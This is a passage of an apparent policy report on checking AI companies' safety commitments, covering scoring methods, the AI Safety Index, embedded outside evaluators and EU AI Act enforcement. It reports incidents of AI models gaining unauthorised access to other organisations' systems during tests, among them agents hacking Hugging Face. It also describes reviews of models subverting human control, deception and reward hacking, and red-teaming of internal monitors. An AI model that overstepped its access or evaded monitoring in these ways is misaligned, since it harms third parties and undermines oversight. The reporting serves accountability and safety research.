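| Whistleblower tool | November 2025 | People with a professional connection to a provider | Any breach of the AI Act by a model provider, or involving an AI system that the AI Office supervises | Yes |
| Channel for downstream providers | July 2026 | Businesses that build AI systems on someone else's model | Breaches of the model duties in Articles 53 to 55 | No |
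| Complaints tool | 2026 | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not the model duties | No |

The European Commission's whistleblower tool is open to contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that they can upload documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The follow-up questions matter because a single anonymous message is often too vague to act on. But whistleblowers had little beyond anonymity to protect them for the tool's first eight months. The EU's legal protection against retaliation covers breaches of the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

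Article 89 of the *EU AI Act* requires a business that complains about its model provider to describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why it thinks the provider broke them. The business must also identify itself, as must anyone who uses the general complaints tool, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

If a university researcher finds that a provider has not tested a model for a serious risk, none of these three channels accepts the complaint. The researcher is not an insider and has no product built on the model, and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The researcher can still write to the AI Office, as anyone can. Campaign groups and journalists, who have found many of the known lapses, are in the same position.

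All three channels also concern breaches of the law. An employee who sees a signatory ignore the EU code has to explain which legal duty the company broke, though the AI Office may also monitor adherence to the code and can use the information. Since August 2026, the AI Office can also formally demand documents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call do not name anyone to receive such reports from employees. Whoever runs such a code could at least set up a secure inbox for them.

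### Scoring one company

After collecting the evidence, the assessor has to decide how to handle questions that cannot be settled from it. In a hypothetical example, a code has 30 indicators, and two companies have each met 18 of them.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Shown met | 18 | 18 |
| Shown unmet | 4 | 12 |
| No evidence | 8 | 0 |
| Score if every gap is a failure | 60% | 60% |
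| Score if every gap is a success | 87% | 60% |
| Score on indicators with evidence only | 82% | 60% |

Company A met 18 of the 30 points, failed four and said nothing about eight, so its true score lies between 60% and about 87%. Company B met 18 and failed 12, so its score is exactly 60%. An assessor who publishes only "60%" for both hides this difference. The assessor should ask Company A about the eight points it didn't address, while Company B has 12 known failures to fix.

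The 82% in the last row is the most dangerous figure in the table to rely on, though it looks like a sensible compromise. It is accurate only if the missing answers resemble the known ones, and companies are more likely to publish good news. Scoring this way also rewards concealment. If Company A hid its four failures, it would have 18 successes out of 18 and a perfect score.

The upper end of the range has a milder version of the same problem, because hiding the four failures would raise it from 87% to 100%, while the lower end would stay at 60%. A ranking that needs a single number should therefore use the lower end and print the range next to it. The White House study in effect used the lower end. Using the lower end is harsh on companies with a good reason for secrecy, so they should be able to show their evidence to an assessor in confidence.

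Companies that answered the G7 questionnaire object strongly to any ranking because they think it could penalise honesty and deter participation. Some repeated the objection when Ema and colleagues showed them a sample ranking. A ranking can penalise honesty if it ignores missing evidence, but under the lower figure a company that admits a failure scores no worse than one that says nothing. The concern about participation is harder to address. The best remedy is probably to list the companies that refuse to take part and score them on whatever evidence is public.

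### Grades and weights

Yes-or-no scores are quick and leave little room for argument, but they give the same mark to a company that tested its model thoroughly and one that barely did so. Graded scores can separate the two if each grade has a written definition. Without definitions, assessors will grade the same evidence differently, and the scores will be no more precise than a yes or no. For a promise to test models before release, 0 could stand for no testing, 1 for a policy that promises it, 2 for published results on the current model, and 3 for results that an outsider has confirmed. "No evidence" should remain a separate mark. Written reasons for each score, like those SaferAI published, also help.

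Weights matter even more, and they can decide who comes first. The figures below are also invented.

| | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 90% | 60% |
| Outside testing | 70% | 60% |
| Security of model weights | 30% | 60% |
| Average with equal weights | 63% | 60% |
| Average with security counted twice | 55% | 60% |

Company C scores higher than Company D if the three commitments count equally. The order changes if security counts for more than one and a third times as much as each of the others, for example if it counts twice, even though neither company has done anything differently.

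Averaging all the indicators is also a choice of weights. It makes a commitment with seven indicators count more than twice as much as one with three, perhaps only because the drafters found more to ask about it. It is better to score each commitment first and then weight the commitments openly. A good assessor also tries several plausible sets of weights, reports whether the ranking holds, and declares a tie if it does not.

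The assessor should report breaches of some commitments separately instead of averaging them into a score. For example, a company that releases a model above its own risk threshold has broken the central promise of its framework, and a good record on watermarks does not make up for that.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known public scoring exercise is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered public evidence and sent out a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score on a scale from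 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
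| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety, which concerns a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the weakest domain for almost every company. The overall ranking seems fairly reliable, because the gaps between the top four companies are large and the leaders do well in almost every domain. Small differences in grade are much less reliable. The institute appears to round grades down, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though the institute itself gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage. If it rounded to the nearest grade, xAI and DeepSeek would get a D- and only Mistral would fail.

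Z.ai ranks above Alibaba by 0.01 points, although Alibaba's letter grade is the same or better in every domain. Giving governance slightly more weight would probably reverse their order. Unlike Alibaba, Z.ai answered the survey, and taking part is itself one of the indicators. The five companies that answered hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to reward.

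The index measures safety practice in general, so a company's grade does not show whether it kept its promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode, because of the weakened pledges to pause. The weakening of these pledges was the most important change, but it did not show in the overall grades. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same grades as in the previous edition, and Meta's went up.

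The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also left out the protection of model weights because companies disclose too little about it. One of its experts said that the grades for current harms were not fully representative because they rely heavily on standard safety tests. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against treating the scores as certificates of how safely a model performs in use.

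Military work is a more specific problem. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the panel criticised the company at the top of the index for "questionable military engagements". This is awkward for both the ranking and the scoring. The experts explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence contracts. Whatever one thinks of the conduct, the comparison is unfair because the indicator affects one company's grade and not its competitors'.

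### How scoring goes wrong

Scores often reward companies for their written policies rather than their conduct. A sign of this is a high score for a policy alongside a poor record in practice, which the Future of Life Institute's experts found for whistleblowing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An assessor can reduce this problem by scoring the document and the conduct separately, and by capping the total score for any commitment supported only by a document.

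Assessors also disagree with each other. When grading governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some of the institute's experts saw too little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. A written rule on how to treat missing evidence would have settled this dispute. The institute publishes an average but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far apart the experts were.

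Raw agreement rates can also be misleading. The two scorers in the White House study agreed on 76% of the items, but two people who each said "yes" at random about half the time would agree on 50%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.5 here, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whoever runs a code should have two people score every item independently, and should publish a chance-corrected agreement figure for each indicator. The indicators with the lowest agreement need rewriting.

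Finally, companies learn what earns points. Bogen and colleagues found that some smaller firms filled their G7 reports with references to standards, or with promotional language, to look more mature than their size would suggest. Signs that a company is working to the rubric include phrases copied from the indicators, improvements only on scored items, and a jump in scores soon after the criteria are published. Working to the rubric is harmless, even welcome, when earning a point requires the conduct that matters, such as running a proper test, but it is a problem when a paragraph of text is enough.

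The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes it possible to track companies over time but also lets them prepare for the assessment. A code could keep most of its indicators fixed and each year add a few that companies do not see in advance, based on commitments they have already made. If a company does well on the familiar indicators and badly on the new ones, its score probably reflects its preparation more than its conduct.

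## Checking companies' claims from the inside

Companies disclose so little about how they protect their model weights that no scoring method can show whether a company has done everything it promised or nothing. To find out, outsiders have to see the company's records and talk to its staff. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders do this on their premises, and six American companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year.

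### What public documents leave open

Some of this secrecy helps prevent theft, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that other details, such as how much computing power the company uses, are commercially sensitive. But a company with weak security can give the same reasons for withholding information.

Internal use is just as hard to see. Companies use their newest models for their own coding and experiments, often long before releasing them to the public. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, points out that some of the worst risks may arise in this period, for example if a model tampers with the training of its successor. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in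 2026, the problem had arisen much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it, according to Apollo.

Readers can also learn little about a test's quality from its published result. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey about how its staff used them. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Outsiders can hardly spot that kind of mistake without seeing the underlying answers.

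Sometimes the company itself doesn't know all the relevant facts. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, Anthropic staff who were assembling transcripts for an outside check by METR found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed, before METR had read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

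### How an outside check works

Suppose a company has promised that only employees who need its model weights can access them. Before the check, the company and the outside checker agree in writing on which systems and months it will cover and what the checker may publish. If the agreement covers the main storage system but not the copies that research teams use for experiments, the company may pass even though its weights are easy to steal.

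The checker then asks for the access rules, the list of people with access, the logs and any internal reviews. METR's pilot of early 2026, which examined risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives an idea of what companies will hand over. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company shared non-public information and provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The material for a review of a single report is more modest. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what METR received, including passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

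Staff may not follow the written rules, so the checker also interviews them, preferably without their managers present. An engineer might explain that colleagues share an account when they are in a hurry, which no policy document would mention.

The checker should also choose which records to inspect. Suppose a company granted access to its model's weights 2,000 times last year, and 100 of those grants broke its rules. A checker who draws 40 grants at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one that broke the rules. If the company picks the 40, it could leave out all of the violations.

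For some promises, the checker can repeat a test or watch the company run it. Attacking the safeguards is better still, because a company can't get a good result by rewriting its policy. METR's staff have done this at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates*. One of them spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses.

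In its written findings, the checker should state separately whether the company's claim is probably true and whether the company's evidence was good enough to show that. It should also list what it asked for and did not get. The company normally sees a draft so that it can correct errors and protect secrets. In the four-company pilot, METR wrote private reports for the companies, got approval for the details it wanted to disclose, and then published a report.

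### The arrangements of late 2026

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's embedded assessors | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2026 | November 2026 | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Who chooses the checker | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | For METR, its donors | Each company |
| What the checker can see | Much of what an employee can | Whatever the agreed scope covers | The company's internal controls |
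| Who can redact or delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | No announced rule |
| Who receives the report | The public, after redaction | The public, after redaction | A committee of the company's board |

Anthropic's arrangement goes furthest. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, under which evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. That is close to what a voluntary code needs from a monitor. Six METR employees started in October, with company equipment and access to internal tools (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees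 Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee level" access too. The programme that followed in November looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors with separate assignments: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could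 detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. This conclusion seems right. Narrow assignments do have an advantage, since a small team can probably answer a narrow question in six weeks, while employee-like access with no fixed question could lead to months of reading and no clear finding. But a good report from Transluce would reveal nothing about how OpenAI guards its weights, and readers may not notice that limit.

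The White House Accord covers more companies, but its terms are weaker. Four of its six signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have announced nothing comparable to the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the accord could subject them to a new kind of outside check. In Anthropic's wording, the companies pledged to work with external "auditors or evaluators". The difference matters because an auditor usually checks conduct against a standard, while an evaluator may only test a model. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible.

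The order of the deadlines is also odd. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for external auditors. Auditors will therefore have no common standard to apply in the first month. This does little harm if they spend January preparing, but it would do more if companies signed contracts in December with a narrow scope and then treated the January standards as outside it.

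### A worked case: METR and Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its eight claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they could not do much harm unnoticed; that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely; and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop most of the harm if a model did misbehave. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models.

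*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, assessed this argument for METR. The reviewers had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so they worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing from the company.

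Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. Their conclusion could therefore soon be out of date, since a more capable model would weaken the main reason for it even if Anthropic kept every safeguard in place.

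The reviewers also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. A correct finding of low risk does not show that the methods would detect a high one. These reservations are more useful than the overall conclusion, on which METR agreed with Anthropic.

The internal version also contained examples, withheld from the public, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who assessed the public version correctly could still have scored the monitoring too generously. This is probably the clearest case so far of confidential access changing an assessment of an AI company, although readers have to take the reviewers' word for what the examples contained.

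For its next assessment of Anthropic, METR had much better access but also encountered more redaction. For two reports published on 5 November, it saw the private risk report and extensive other data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. However, it found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is directly relevant to whether a company is following its safety framework.

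METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The November team saw a great deal but could publish much less of it, whereas the October reviewers could publish everything from the relatively little they saw. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because the most revealing evidence is often what competitors would most want.

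### What can compromise the checker

A checker that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR deals with this by refusing money from AI companies. It relies mostly on donations, cannot accept any from employees of frontier AI companies, and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It still uses significant free model access from the companies it assesses. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it could probably survive losing any one company's goodwill. An auditor hired under the White House Accord will be in a weaker position if it hopes for a contract the following year.

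Gyges still doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

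The point about authority is correct, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic's comparison of the METR team with resident bank examiners is therefore too flattering. The evidence of bias is mixed. METR agreed with Anthropic's bottom line in its reviews of February's research section and of both sections it examined from August. A friendly reviewer would do that, but so could an honest one if the risk was in fact low, and METR published serious criticism each time. A better test will come when a reviewer concludes that a risk is high and a release has to wait.

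Companies can also limit a check by restricting its scope, and the best defence is for the checker to publish those limits with the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this as essential to Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. METR has a similar right to disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Every code that relies on outside checkers should include this right. It doesn't require the company to reveal any secrets, and without it readers can't tell a thorough report from one with the important parts removed.

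A code could require a reason for each redaction, chosen from a short list such as security, personal data or commercial secrets. It could also let a second body, such as a regulator, see the full text. A company would then find it riskier to redact a passage merely because it was embarrassing. The code should also limit delays, because a report on a model's safety is much less useful if it appears after the company has replaced the model.

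Pressure on employees is the hardest kind to see. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

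Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company is entitled to punish employees who leak secrets, and safety researchers can leak them too. But monitoring may suffer even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one apparently over contact with an outside evaluator, will probably say less in the next interview.

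OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors, published five weeks later, include sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes. A good rule for these discussions would list what staff may tell an assessor without asking permission and forbid penalizing them for sharing it. It would also let the assessor report to someone outside the company's management if an employee suffered for cooperating. The company should write the rule before the first interview, because after that employees bear the risk of any ambiguity.

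Outside checks put companies at risk too, because each checker is another place secrets can leak from. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident. Still, a company can reasonably ask checkers to work on its premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, even though this also makes it easier for the company to watch them.

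### Standards for audits, and a public body that can do them

Financial auditors follow common standards, so a reader knows roughly what a clean opinion means. AI has no comparable standards yet, though researchers have proposed some of the parts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) discusses how an outside party could check whether a company is following its own safety framework. It sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for who should do the review, what information they should use and what they should disclose. These reviews would suit the Seoul commitments well, since the commitments have no such check.

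*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such labels would be useful now because they would give METR's October review, which relied on one document, a lower level than an assessment by people who had spent months inside the company.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing has run ahead of the science. Cotra works at METR, but the essay gives personal views. Companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well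 on those tests. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop proper standards if the judgement has to stay opaque. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch, as cited by EconoTimes, that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

This objection is strong for questions such as whether a model has hidden goals, but much weaker for many of the promises in voluntary codes. An auditor can find out who has access to the model weights, whether a test took place before release, or whether an executive overruled the test's result, all without new science. A first audit standard could cover these questions and leave the rest to evaluators, who would report their judgements and how confident they are in them.

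Even with a good standard, the company would still choose who checks it. In November 2026, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council asking the EU to build its own capacity to verify providers' claims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined them. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the letter argues that the law's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims such as those about computing power and test results.

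The AI Office has had the legal power to evaluate models since August 2026, but it needs people who can run the tests and interpret the results. For now it buys some of that expertise from outside, including from METR, which has a contract to advise it on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR, a small organisation, also works inside two of the companies the AI Office regulates. This overlap may be unavoidable while so few people have the skills, but a mistake in METR's methods could go unnoticed in every check.

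Claims about computing power would be a sensible place for the EU to start. When a provider rents computers from a cloud company, that company has its own records of what the provider used, and the AI Office could compare them with the figure the provider reported. Test results are harder to verify, because the AI Office would need access to the model and staff able to repeat the test.

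## Responding to a suspected breach: the EU code since August 2026

Most AI codes offer no guidance on what to do when a check suggests that a signatory has broken a promise, because nobody runs them. The AI Office runs the EU code and can now demand documents, test models and require changes. The Commission can fine companies that breach the legal duties behind the code. The first case concerns AI models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. By early December 2026 the Commission had only asked questions, though it was reportedly preparing formal investigations.

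### From a question to a referral

Under the commitment on outside testing drafted earlier, an evaluator gets access to a model at least 30 days before the public does. If a company opens a free preview only 22 days after giving the evaluator access, the code's administrator should first ask the company in writing what happened and set a deadline for the reply. The reply may settle the matter, for example by showing that the evaluator recorded the wrong date or had confirmed that the results for an earlier version still applied.

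If the company's answer does not resolve the suspected breach, the administrator can publish the finding alongside the company's reply. Any question the company refused to answer is also worth publishing. How much publication hurts the company depends on who reads it. A bank choosing between two models might care a good deal, but European carmakers made faster progress towards their target only when a law was coming, even though the public could already see that they were behind.

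The administrator can also require a correction plan. The eight missing days can't be recovered, so the plan would have to cover what the company does now, such as letting the evaluator finish the tests, and what it will change before the next release. Each item needs a date and someone outside the company to confirm it.

A company that refuses, or that breaks the same promise again, can lose its place in the code. Removal is an awkward sanction because it frees the company from all its other promises, and a code without a leading developer covers less of the risk. Suspension is easier to use if the code keeps the company's promises in force during the suspension. A suspended company loses the credit for signing but can return.

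Finally, the administrator can pass the evidence to a regulator. The American nuclear industry's safety body did this twice, and one referral ended in a shutdown. But a referral only works if a law covers the conduct. California could look into a large developer that ignores its own safety framework, because state law requires the developer to follow it, whereas a promise of 30 days' access may not be covered by any law.

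| Step | What the company stands to lose | Can a purely voluntary code use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Some staff time | Yes, but it cannot compel an answer |
| Publish the finding | Reputation, perhaps customers | Yes |
| Require a correction plan | The cost of the changes | Yes, if staying in the code depends on it |
| Suspend or remove the company | The credit for having signed | Yes, if the text provides for it |
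| Refer the case to a regulator | Whatever the law allows | Only if the conduct may also break a law |

The code should set out these steps before anyone signs. An administrator who invents a sanction afterwards will look arbitrary, and the company can leave. Even a well-drafted voluntary code gives its administrator no power to seize documents or take a model off the market. Signatories could agree by contract to pay if they breach a code, but none of the seven codes includes such a term.

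### What the AI Office can demand

Until August 2026 the AI Office, too, could only ask companies to cooperate. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. Since 2 August the office has had three powers under the AI Act, all backed by the threat of a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as steps of increasing severity.

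Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and information from any provider, such as technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model's risks. The Commission also reserves the right to interview staff during investigations, according to Fortune (2026). If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another, and the company risks a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that giving a misleading answer or blocking an evaluation is also punishable on its own. A company can therefore owe a fine before anyone has shown that its model is dangerous, whereas under the Seoul commitments it can ignore every question without penalty.

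Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough, or when its Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert about a concrete risk. Stieffatre reports that the office has two weeks to decide whether to act on such an alert.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the access that the European Commission can require. This can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR similar access, but it cannot lawfully refuse the Commission.

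The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, but it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert who seems to lack independence. These rules do not automatically exclude experts who have worked with providers, but they may make the people who know the models best the hardest to appoint, including those at METR and Apollo Research, which work inside companies the AI Office regulates.

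Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often settle by promising to change their conduct. This works better when the commitments are specific, because a vague promise is hard to check even when it is binding.

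In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before an investigation ends, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the evidence must point at first sight to an infringement.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The first claim conflicts with Article 93. Scannell also said that a restriction might not matter if the model stayed available on the internet. This objection is stronger, at least for models with downloadable weights, because no order can recall copies that thousands of people already have.

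### Working out a fine

Under Article 101, the maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, so a company with €100 million in turnover could owe 15% of it. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

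These figures can go into the earlier inequality, in which a company keeps a promise when compliance costs less than the expected loss from a breach. Suppose the company with €20 billion in turnover sees a 20% chance that the Commission will detect a breach and fine it. If it expects the maximum fine, its expected loss is €120 million, which would justify a large safety programme. If it expects a tenth of the maximum, its expected loss is €12 million. The Commission's first fines will therefore matter a great deal, because until then companies can only guess how large a fine to expect.

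A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is only about eleven days' sales. A company competing closely with its rivals might accept that to release a model early. Losing the European market for several months could cost it far more, so the power to withdraw a model may deter large companies better than the power to fine them.

Before it can fine a company, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The company can see the documents behind the findings, but normally only its outside lawyers and experts see them unredacted. The Commission then fines the company or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if the company gave it misleading information or broke a binding commitment. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or five years from the end of the conduct if it is continuing,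 according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or require changes without first opening proceedings, and opening them does not prove a breach.

### What difference a signature makes

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its legal duties, but not merely for breaking the EU code. The maximum fine is the same whether or not the provider signed the code. Signing does affect where the AI Office starts its inquiry and who has to explain whether the provider complied.

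Suppose two providers each report a serious incident but leave out its root cause. One has signed the code, so the AI Office can see at once from the list in Measure 9.2 that an item is missing. The signatory agreed to include the root cause, so it can hardly argue that this was unnecessary. The other provider never accepted the list and can argue that its own procedure meets the legal duty equally well. But it has to show this, and the AI Office will probably need several rounds of questions before it can decide.

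Christoph argues that if the office visibly asks more of non-signatories, companies such as Meta will have a real incentive to sign. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from those requests that the office expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that not every provider got the questions on security, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. She did not say which ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether signatories were asked fewer questions.

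Signing the code has not protected companies from scrutiny after something went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole code, and they have faced the most pointed questions so far, at least in public.

### The first case, July to December 2026

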